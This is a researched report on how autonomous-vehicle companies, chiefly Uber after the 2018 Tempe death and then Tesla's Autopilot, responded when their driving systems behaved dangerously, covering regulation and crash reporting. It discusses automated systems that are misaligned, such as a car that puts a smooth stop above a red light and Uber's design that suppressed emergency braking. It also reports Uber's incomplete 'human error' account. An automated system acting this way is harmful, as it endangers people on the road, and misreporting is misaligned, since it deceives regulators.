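# How autonomous vehicle companies responded when their systems behaved dangerously

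## What the cars are, who can stop them, and how a company can respond

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that a computer can drive while nobody inside steers, brakes or watches the road. American companies have tested such vehicles on public roads since around 2009, and a few now sell rides in them. The largest, Waymo, is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and runs driverless taxis ("robotaxis") in a growing number of cities. Carmakers, especially Tesla, sell private cars whose software does much of the steering and braking while the owner remains the driver. Vehicles of both kinds have killed or injured people since 2016, and some kept breaking the same traffic rule after their makers knew about it. Each company's response depended on how its system worked, who had the power to stop its cars, and what the law required it to report.

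### How the software drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, within set limits, without needing a human driver. Most designs repeat four steps many times a second.

The system first perceives its surroundings by turning measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. It then predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths, each with a probability. Next it plans by generating candidate paths for the car and choosing the one with the lowest total penalty. It penalizes paths for coming close to people, breaking a traffic rule, braking harshly and losing time. Finally, a controller converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

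An early error can affect every later step. If the perception system labels a cyclist as a parked object, the prediction system forecasts no movement, and a planner that is working correctly may steer the car into the cyclist's path. Some newer systems combine several steps in one trained neural network. The network still has to perform the same tasks, but engineers have more trouble finding where a mistake began.

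Every ADS also has operating limits on the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it may drive, which engineers call its "operational design domain". The limits can be narrow. In 2022, according to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022), California let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, carry passengers in San Francisco only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles per hour. Waymo could drive at any hour and at up to 65 miles per hour. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain, and both still needed a safety operator, a person paid to sit in the car, watch and take over when needed.

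After a fault or a crash, an ADS should carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane or pulling over, to reach a stable stop. When it cannot interpret a scene, it can request remote assistance. Engineers define this as information or advice from a human at a distance, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal crash investigator, uses their definition in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software still drives, so if the human gives a wrong answer, the software will act on it.

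SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, restates them in plain words in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay "fully and continuously engaged". With a Level 3 system, the driver may look away but must take back control when the system signals. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its limits and needs no human ready to take over.

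The main safety difference between Level 2 and Level 4 is who has to notice a failure. At Level 2, the driver does. If the software misses a lorry across the road, the driver must notice both the lorry and the software's mistake within a second or two, perhaps after an hour without problems. At Level 4, nobody in the car is responsible for watching, so either the system detects its own failure or someone outside does, possibly too late. Test cars are harder to classify because a safety operator watches a system that its makers intend for Level 4. NHTSA classes such a prototype as an ADS whether or not an operator is aboard.

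The levels also determine who has authority. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for commercial service, covers Levels 3 to 5 but not driver assistance. The department's power to suspend a robotaxi permit therefore does not extend to a private Tesla on Autopilot. The department can still regulate how such a car is advertised, because the same rules forbid terms likely to make a reasonable person believe that an ordinary car is autonomous.

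### Three kinds of dangerous behaviour

Suppose a driverless car runs a red light. It may have failed at perception or control, for example because low sun washed out the camera image and the software registered a green light. It may have followed an unsafe design, for example because its engineers programmed it to finish any turn it has begun, even on red and into a crossing full of people. Or it may have weighed two legitimate goals wrongly. In that case, it might register the red light and have room to stop, but assign a higher penalty to braking hard with a van close behind than to running the light.

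The AI research term "misaligned" fits some of these cases better than others. A system is misaligned when it competently does something its makers did not want or the law forbids. The sun-blinded car is not misaligned, because it failed in competence. The car that ranked a smooth stop above a red light plainly is misaligned, since it perceived the scene correctly and controlled itself well but did the wrong thing.

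"Misaligned" is a fair word for an unsafe design when engineers wrote a rule without foreseeing its result, as with the unfinished turn. The software follows the rule and produces an outcome that nobody wanted. In other cases the company knowingly chose the behaviour, for example by letting its cars exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. Such a system does what its maker intended and conflicts only with the law. It can still be called misaligned with the law, but the fault lies in a decision by managers, and the word tends to obscure their role.

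Conflicts between goals don't arise simply from bad engineering, since the permit rules themselves contain one. The California DMV requires each manufacturer to certify that its system obeys traffic law except when breaking it is "necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or on the road. Someone has to express that exception as numbers for the software that plans the car's movements. The rules also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, which must cover "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function", among other things. Engineers use "functional safety" for dangers caused by malfunctioning parts and "safety of the intended function" for dangers from systems that work as built. The second category is not the same as misalignment, because it includes cases nobody would call misaligned, such as a working camera that cannot pick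 out a dark coat at night.

The three cars at the red light look identical to a bystander. Telling them apart requires the sensor recordings and the planner's scores, and the company holds both. California can demand data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but outsiders seldom see it, so the public classification of an incident often depends on the company's own account.

### Who can stop a fleet

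The company can stop its cars faster than anyone else. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and controls their software, so it can ground all of them without asking anyone. A firm that sells driver assistance can switch the feature off by remote update, but this takes away something its customers paid for.

NHTSA's power comes from the law on defects. It treats both ADS and Level 2 systems as "motor vehicle equipment", which brings them under the same statute as brakes and air bags. The agency does not license a model before sale, but it can investigate afterwards and compel a recall, which is a legal declaration of a safety defect with a free remedy. For driving software, the remedy is usually an update, so cars can stay on the road. If the agency doubts that the remedy worked, it can open another investigation, called a recall query. Federal law has lacked a standard for how a self-driving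 car must behave in traffic. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was still developing such requirements in July 2026. The NTSB determines probable causes and issues recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them.

A robotaxi company in California needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may be on the road. Under the current rules, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety operator and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars. The company needs new approval to add an area, a type of road or different hours, or to raise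 its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Adding cars of an approved model inside the approved area is not on that list, so a fleet can grow considerably without a new decision by the department.

Under the 2018 rules, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Since 28 April 2026 it can also reduce the size of a fleet, restrict the areas, road types, weather or hours in which the cars drive, or require a human in the car. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can act at once. The company may request a hearing, which must be held within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. The department used this power to restrict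 Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, changing the company's permit without suspending it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to restrict its freeway service elsewhere too (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

The other agency is the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. A company must first hold a DMV permit, and it also needs a CPUC permit to carry the public, as the commission said when it admitted Waymo to its driverless pilot programme. In *Resolution TL-19144*, the commission asserts the power to "modify, suspend, or revoke" what it has granted. It can therefore stop a company's passenger service, while the DMV can stop the driving. A company needs approval from both agencies to expand.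 The DMV approved Waymo's extension to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California in 2025, and the commission followed in August 2026, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

### The crash-reporting order

These agencies can act on a crash only if they know about it. On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems and ADS, the most serious within 24 hours. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) describes the order's scope. NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently on 24 April 2025, effective 16 June.

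The current version gives a company five calendar days to report a serious crash after it has notice of it. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person, or an air bag deployed. For an ADS, but not for Level 2, a crash is also serious if a vehicle was towed away. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it handed back control just before the collision. Companies report less serious ADS crashes with property damage monthly. Level 2 has no monthly report, so if a Tesla on Autopilot crashes and is towed, but nobody is hurt and no air bag deploys, the crash does not have to be reported.

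Even a news story or a lawsuit counts as "notice," whether or not the company has verified it. Failing to answer "timely, fully, or truthfully" can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before the 2025 amendment, there was talk of repealing the order. According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the amendment kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some of the duties. The amended order runs for three years from issue, to April 2028. Filings under it were still making news in November 2026, when Hill and Parkinson (2026) drew on them in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. California requires companies to keep sending the same reports to the DMV for crashes in the state if NHTSA rescinds the order.

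The order covers only crashes, which leaves a large gap. A company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that drives the wrong way down an empty street. NHTSA can still investigate, but it has to learn of the incident from someone else. California has tried to close part of the gap. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer there can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The California State Assembly paper notes that the notice carries no specified penalty. The crash data also need to be read with care. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so totals can exceed the number of crashes, and a count without the miles driven is a poor measure of risk.

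### What a company can do, and what it can leave unsaid

After a dangerous event a company has roughly five courses open to it, and press statements tend to run them together.

| Response | What the company does | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | Stops building the system | Nothing, or a sale of the remains |
| Pausing driving | Takes some or all cars off public roads for a time | Engineering, simulation, closed-track tests |
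| Narrowing operating limits | Bars the system from certain roads, speeds, weather or hours | Driving everywhere else |
| Patching while driving | Writes and installs a software fix | Driving as before, with the fault present until the update arrives |
| Expanding regardless | Adds cars, places or conditions before it has shown that the fault is gone | Everything, on a larger scale |

A company may pause voluntarily or under an order, and it may describe an ordered pause as voluntary, so the date of the order matters. A recall differs from a pause because most software recalls are patches with a legal notice attached, although California may suspend the affected cars while a recall on their driving system remains open. A company can also combine these courses, for example by narrowing its limits in one city and opening service in another in the same week. The table's standard, "shown that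 the fault is gone", is hard to meet because a rare fault may not recur for many miles even if it hasn't been fixed.

The word "concealment" also covers too many different ways of reporting a crash. If the car that runs the red light hits a cyclist and the company tells NHTSA that the light was green, it has made a false statement. If it reports the collision but leaves out the light, that is an omission. If it gives a complete account on the twentieth day, it has reported late. If it gives NHTSA everything on time but has the description blanked in the public copy, that is redaction, which the order permits. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider trying to work out what kind of failure it was would most want those three items. Hill and Parkinson raise the same complaint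 about the Tesla filings.

Only a knowingly false statement or a knowing omission counts as concealment without further argument. A late report can result from confusion, and it becomes concealment when evidence shows that the company waited in order to keep someone from finding out. Redaction hides facts from the public but not from the regulator. California's rules draw a similar distinction by severity. The DMV can suspend a company after 30 days' notice for incorrect or misleading information in a filing, and immediately for misrepresenting the safety of its driving system. The date also matters, because a company that did not report a crash to NHTSA in 2018 could not have been violating an order that the agency issued in 2021.

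## Uber: the Tempe death and the end of its programme, 2016 to 2020

Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to build cars that could carry passengers without a driver. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, called the work "existential for us" (Issac and Wakabayashi, 2017, *Uber lawsuit highlights the rush to conquer driverless cars*). On 18 March 2018, one of the group's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's cars were in Arizona largely because of a dispute with California fifteen months earlier.

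### San Francisco without a permit

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. It had no state testing permit, and California told it to stop the same day, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Uber refused to apply for a permit. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's "active physical control or monitoring", and Uber argued that its cars fell outside this definition because they needed constant monitoring (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). The wording gave that argument some support, but the same argument would have exempted nearly every test car in the state, since other companies' cars had operators too. Getting a permit would also have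 been little burden, since the California DMV said it could issue one in under 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016).

On launch day, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed an Uber car running a red light outside the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art. Uber suspended the operator, called the incident "human error" and said such errors were why it believed in self-driving cars (Worland (2016), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*). SFist (2016) carried a second report from the same day, by a former business reporter who said an Uber had lurched into a junction on red and nearly hit the car she was riding in. Within a week Uber had also admitted that its cars had trouble crossing bicycle lanes properly (Korosec (2016), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Threat to Bicyclists*), but it kept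 them on the road.

In February 2017, about ten weeks after the "human error" account, Issac and Wakabayashi reported, citing two anonymous employees and internal documents, that the car had been driving itself when it ran the light and that Uber's mapping software had failed to recognize six traffic lights in the area. *Uber’s Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017), like some other retellings, describes these as six missed red lights, which is more than the quoted documents establish. According to SFist (2017), Uber replied that the operator "had time to intervene" but had failed to take over before the stop line.

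Both versions can be true, because a test car's operator is there to catch what the software misses. But Uber's first statement left out the software's failure, which is at least a serious omission, and then used the incident to advertise the software. Nobody has shown whether the people who drafted the statement knew what the internal documents would show.

California's DMV ended the San Francisco pilot on 21 December by revoking the registrations of 16 Uber cars. It said it had issued them improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles (Schneider (2016), in *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber stopped testing there that day and loaded the cars onto trucks for Arizona the next morning. Arizona required no special permit, and its governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". The Register pointed out that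 if Uber took out a California permit in the new year, it would not have to report any data from 2016. Uber did later get a permit, and by March 2018 San Francisco was again one of its five test locations.

Arizona supervised testing very lightly. A 2015 executive order let companies test without applying, provided that someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. After the crash, federal investigators asked whether the state's self-driving committee or its transport and public safety departments had sought safety information from developers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that none had collected any.

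### The crash, second by second

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the federal investigation, gives the fullest account of the Tempe crash and draws on the car's recordings. At 9:58 p.m. the Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation, from the car's left to its right, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A test of her blood later found a high level of methamphetamine, which NTSB thought might explain why she crossed in front of an approaching car.

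The table shows how the software treated her. The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, and the others are calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance left (feet) | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 350 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | about 325 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | about 260 | Vehicle | Standing still |
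| 3.9 | 44.8 | 243 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | about 235 to 165 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | about 160 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | about 150 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | about 90 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | about 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
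| 0.2 | 40.5 | about 12 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors reported no fault, and the system tracked an object in the right place for more than five seconds but wrongly predicted where it was going.

The software predicted an object's movement from its "goal" and its tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's label, and for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane it was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. It then had only one position and could not calculate a speed, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label stayed the same until the next reading, the software could calculate some movement, but it combined this with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that the object would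 continue along the neighbouring lane. Because the label kept changing, the prediction switched between a stationary object and one travelling parallel to the car, neither of which would end up in front of the car.

Labelling her a pedestrian would not have fully solved the problem, because the system did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her crossing from her measured movement, but only if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

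At 1.5 seconds before impact, the object was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around it. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. Avoiding a collision would now take harder braking than the software was allowed to use, which Uber defined as an emergency. The software responded with what Uber called "action suppression", a one-second delay in braking during which the system would check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently to avoid things that were not there.

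The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for nothing at 45 mph can cause a crash behind it. But the design relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency and gave her no signal that one had begun. After the one-second delay, the software would brake up to its permitted limit if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

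The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could recognize pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, and Uber solved both within nine months of the crash.

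The safety operator was Rafaela Vasquez, then 44. She had placed her phone low in the centre console before setting out, and the streaming service's records show that it was playing a television programme throughout the trip. The camera facing her shows that she was looking down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road a lap earlier. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log shows no interaction near the time of the crash.

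### What the delay cost

The car travelled about 280 feet between first detecting Herzberg and registering an emergency, leaving about 70 feet before impact. How much the car could slow in that distance depended on its speed and how hard it braked, since stopping distance equals the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration.

Tempe police found that this car could slow on this road at an average of 0.92 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 43 mph, that gives a stopping distance of about 68 feet. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car just in time if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force, and each tenth adds about six feet at that speed, so the car would probably still have struck her, at perhaps half the actual impact speed of 39 mph.

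Uber's software could not brake like that. It limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), and it limited how quickly deceleration could increase, known as the jerk limit, to 5 metres per second cubed. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds (7 divided by 5) to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds. If Uber had removed the one-second suppression and changed nothing else, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

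Most of the chance to avoid the collision was therefore lost earlier. The car needed roughly 140 feet to stop from its cruising speed under the same gentle braking limits, and it had about 160 feet when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. A correct prediction then, or at any time in the preceding three seconds, would have let the car stop short of her with ordinary braking, without triggering the emergency rules. The crash began as a failure of competence in perception and prediction, and a design that Uber had chosen deliberately then removed most of the remaining chance to make it less severe.

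The other two safeguards, Volvo's factory braking system and the operator, might have worked even later. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The emergency braking came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the simulations the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got a similar result on a closed track, where a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

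### The organization behind the car

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the change, according to Fortune (2018), summarizing a *New York Times* report.

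Besides taking notes, the second person had helped watch the road and made the operator less likely to watch television. An operator working alone also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. The NTSB related this to a long line of research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they supervise a system less well as it improves. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

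Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the operator, but managers seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, sacked nine and retrained the other nine. That is a lot given how rarely managers checked and that Tempe had only 254 operators. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked a recording of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

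The group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. Uber's policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash. Vasquez had never taken one, and her supervisor did not ask for one at the scene. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue had affected her, but treated the missed tests as a sign of how Uber enforced its own rules.

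Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely, and the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber's training course used motorized dummies to rehearse the situation, but the company had not designed its software to predict such crossings.

Uber's files listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal one. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two, once when it hit a bent bollard that stuck out from a bicycle lane and once when an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle into a parked car. Taken alone, those figures suggest that the cars drove fairly cautiously.

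Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran Uber's road tests, emailed executives and lawyers about safety problems on 13 March 2018, five days before Herzberg's death. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports his warning that cars had been damaged almost every other day in February, and quotes his view that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He blamed both the technology and the operators. He also complained that the company had been slow to investigate incidents, including one in which a car had driven along the pavement, according to Smart Cities Dive. He proposed putting the second person back in every car (Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018)).

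Miller's claim of damage every other day implies about 14 incidents in one month, whereas the files NTSB saw showed 37 in a year and a half. NTSB's count was limited to autonomous mode, while Miller may have included manual driving and scrapes too small to record elsewhere. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two counts. His proposal for a second person is easier to judge than his count, because a second person might well have prevented the death and Uber adopted the idea afterwards.

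Gizmodo names two of the recipients: Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving division, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software. Five days is little time to restructure a test programme, but a company can ground a fleet in an afternoon. Miller left Uber that month. His email became public in December 2018, when the technology news site The Information published it after checking its claims with current and former employees (Fortune (2018)).

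Miller was writing when the programme was under pressure to show results. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick in 2017, had considered closing it. Boing Boing (2018), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that the Arizona team saw a planned visit by Khosrowshahi as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride in which no human had to step in. That would have been difficult, because BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reports that Uber's operators in Arizona had been taking over about once a mile a year earlier. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* reports that by March 2018 the cars were still missing a target of 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo averaged almost 5,600. Companies count interventions differently and test on different roads, so the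 ratio does not measure relative danger. But the gap is large enough to show that Uber's cars depended heavily on the person in the driver's seat, at a time when Uber had just halved the number of people in each car.

### The pause in 2018

On 19 March 2018, the day after the crash, Uber stopped all its testing on public roads, in Tempe, Scottsdale, San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Toronto, without being ordered to. On 26 March Governor Ducey of Arizona told the state transport department to suspend Uber's right to test there. Because Uber had already stopped, the order's effect was that the company could no longer decide for itself when to resume testing in the state. In May Uber closed the Tempe operation and laid off its operators, including Vasquez, whom it had already suspended.

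The authorities learned of the death when police reached the scene, within a few minutes of the emergency call. Uber had no federal duty to report it, because the crash-reporting order came three years later. The company gave the NTSB recordings of the whole trip and a playback of the sensor data, and the board's reports contain no sign that it held anything back. Uber was clearly more candid in this investigation than it had been in San Francisco. Within two weeks it had also settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter, on terms that neither side disclosed.

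Some other developers suspended testing after the crash, while others continued. Toyota suspended its automated tests on American public roads, saying that the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. Nvidia, which supplied computing hardware to Uber, suspended its own public-road tests worldwide. The start-up nuTonomy stopped testing in Boston at the city's request and resumed within weeks. Waymo and General Motors' Cruise kept testing. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, said publicly that week that Waymo's cars would have handled the situation.

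A developer whose software kept an object's history when its label changed, and whose cars braked in emergencies, had no technical reason to stop testing over Uber's fault. The split between companies that paused and companies that kept testing therefore does not separate the cautious from the reckless. But outsiders could not check whether a particular developer was in that position, and Arizona did not ask. When NTSB published its findings 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in the state with a person aboard, just as Uber had in March 2018. The board named the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told investigators that Uber's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced it.

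### What Uber changed

Uber commissioned an outside review and carried out its own. It resumed driving on public roads on 20 December 2018, ten days after The Information published Miller's email. Uber had changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. The software no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which cuts the time to reach the old braking ceiling from 1.4 seconds to about a third of a second. Uber also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on alongside Uber's system.

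Uber again put two people in every car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited each person's time in that seat to four hours a shift. It also created a separate safety department, led by an experienced outsider, and gave every employee the right to request a halt to testing.

Uber's largest change was to restrict where and how it tested. Before the crash, it had tested at up to 45 mph, by day and night, in two countries. It restarted only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. Pennsylvania had granted it a permit under the state's voluntary scheme.

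The NTSB gave Uber's changes qualified praise. It found that restoring the Volvo systems had reduced the risk of testing, and that adding a second operator and gaze monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight. It also recommended that Uber finish building its safety management system, a formal structure for finding and controlling risks, which the company expected to complete in about 2024. According to the board's automation paper, Uber had planned some of the technical changes before the fatal crash.

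Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is useful evidence that the repair worked for the case it was made for, but Uber ran the test itself, on a single event that its engineers had been studying for months. A better test would have exposed the software to many unfamiliar pedestrians at 45 mph, but the cars were limited to 25 mph on one loop. No repeat of the Tempe failure became public before Uber gave up the programme, but the cars drove so little and so slowly that this reflects the limits on their driving more than the quality of the software.

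### The criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB's findings do not assign legal blame, but prosecutors also charged Vasquez and not Uber.

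Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the question of Uber's liability to neighbouring Yavapai County because its own prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, wrote in a letter that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She gave no detailed reasons, but recommended further expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would have been able to see that night.

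In 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the television programme and had been looking at work messages on a separate company phone. In July 2023, before trial, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

There is a case for holding the safety driver responsible. She knew the rule against using phones and broke it throughout the trip, and Herzberg would probably have lived if she had been watching the road. But Uber's design relied on her attention just when the software was no longer acting to prevent a crash, and decades of research had shown that people in her position stop paying attention. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, its vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".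 He wrote that Uber's managers had also succumbed to automation complacency, deciding they could do without a second person in the car because tests were going well. A criminal court can deal more easily with one driver's phone use than with a staffing decision spread across a company, which partly explains the outcome in Arizona, where the only person convicted was the one with the least control over the system.

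### The sale to Aurora

The programme continued for 33 months after the crash. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's investment fund agreed to invest $1 billion in it, and in February 2020 California gave Uber a new permit to test with operators aboard. In December 2020 Uber handed the group over to Aurora, a younger self-driving company. Uber received a stake in Aurora and invested $400 million in it, in effect paying Aurora to take over the work.

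Other explanations fit the timing of the sale at least as well as Herzberg's death does. Uber had become a public company in 2019, had never made an annual profit from its operations, and had just lost much of its ride business to the pandemic. Khosrowshahi had considered closing the programme before the crash. The crash then took the programme off the road for nine months and lost it most of its test territory, when it was already far behind Waymo. General Motors later withdrew from robotaxis in a similar position, about fourteen months after Cruise's crash in San Francisco. No regulator made Uber leave the business, and it had permission to test in both Pennsylvania and California when it left.

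## Tesla: from the first Autopilot death to the two-million-car recall, 2016 to 2023

Unlike Uber, Tesla had sold its cars to the public, so the people responsible for catching the software's mistakes were owners, who had no training or supervisor. The first American known to have died while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, crashed in May 2016. NHTSA's investigation of that crash covered 43,781 cars, and the recall Tesla filed in December 2023 covered 2,031,220. Between the crash and the recall, Tesla changed Autopilot many times but never withdrew it, and no regulator ordered it to.

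### How Autopilot checked on the driver

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a chosen speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that the car measured torque, the slight twisting force of a driver's hands, and that the weight of resting hands was enough to register.

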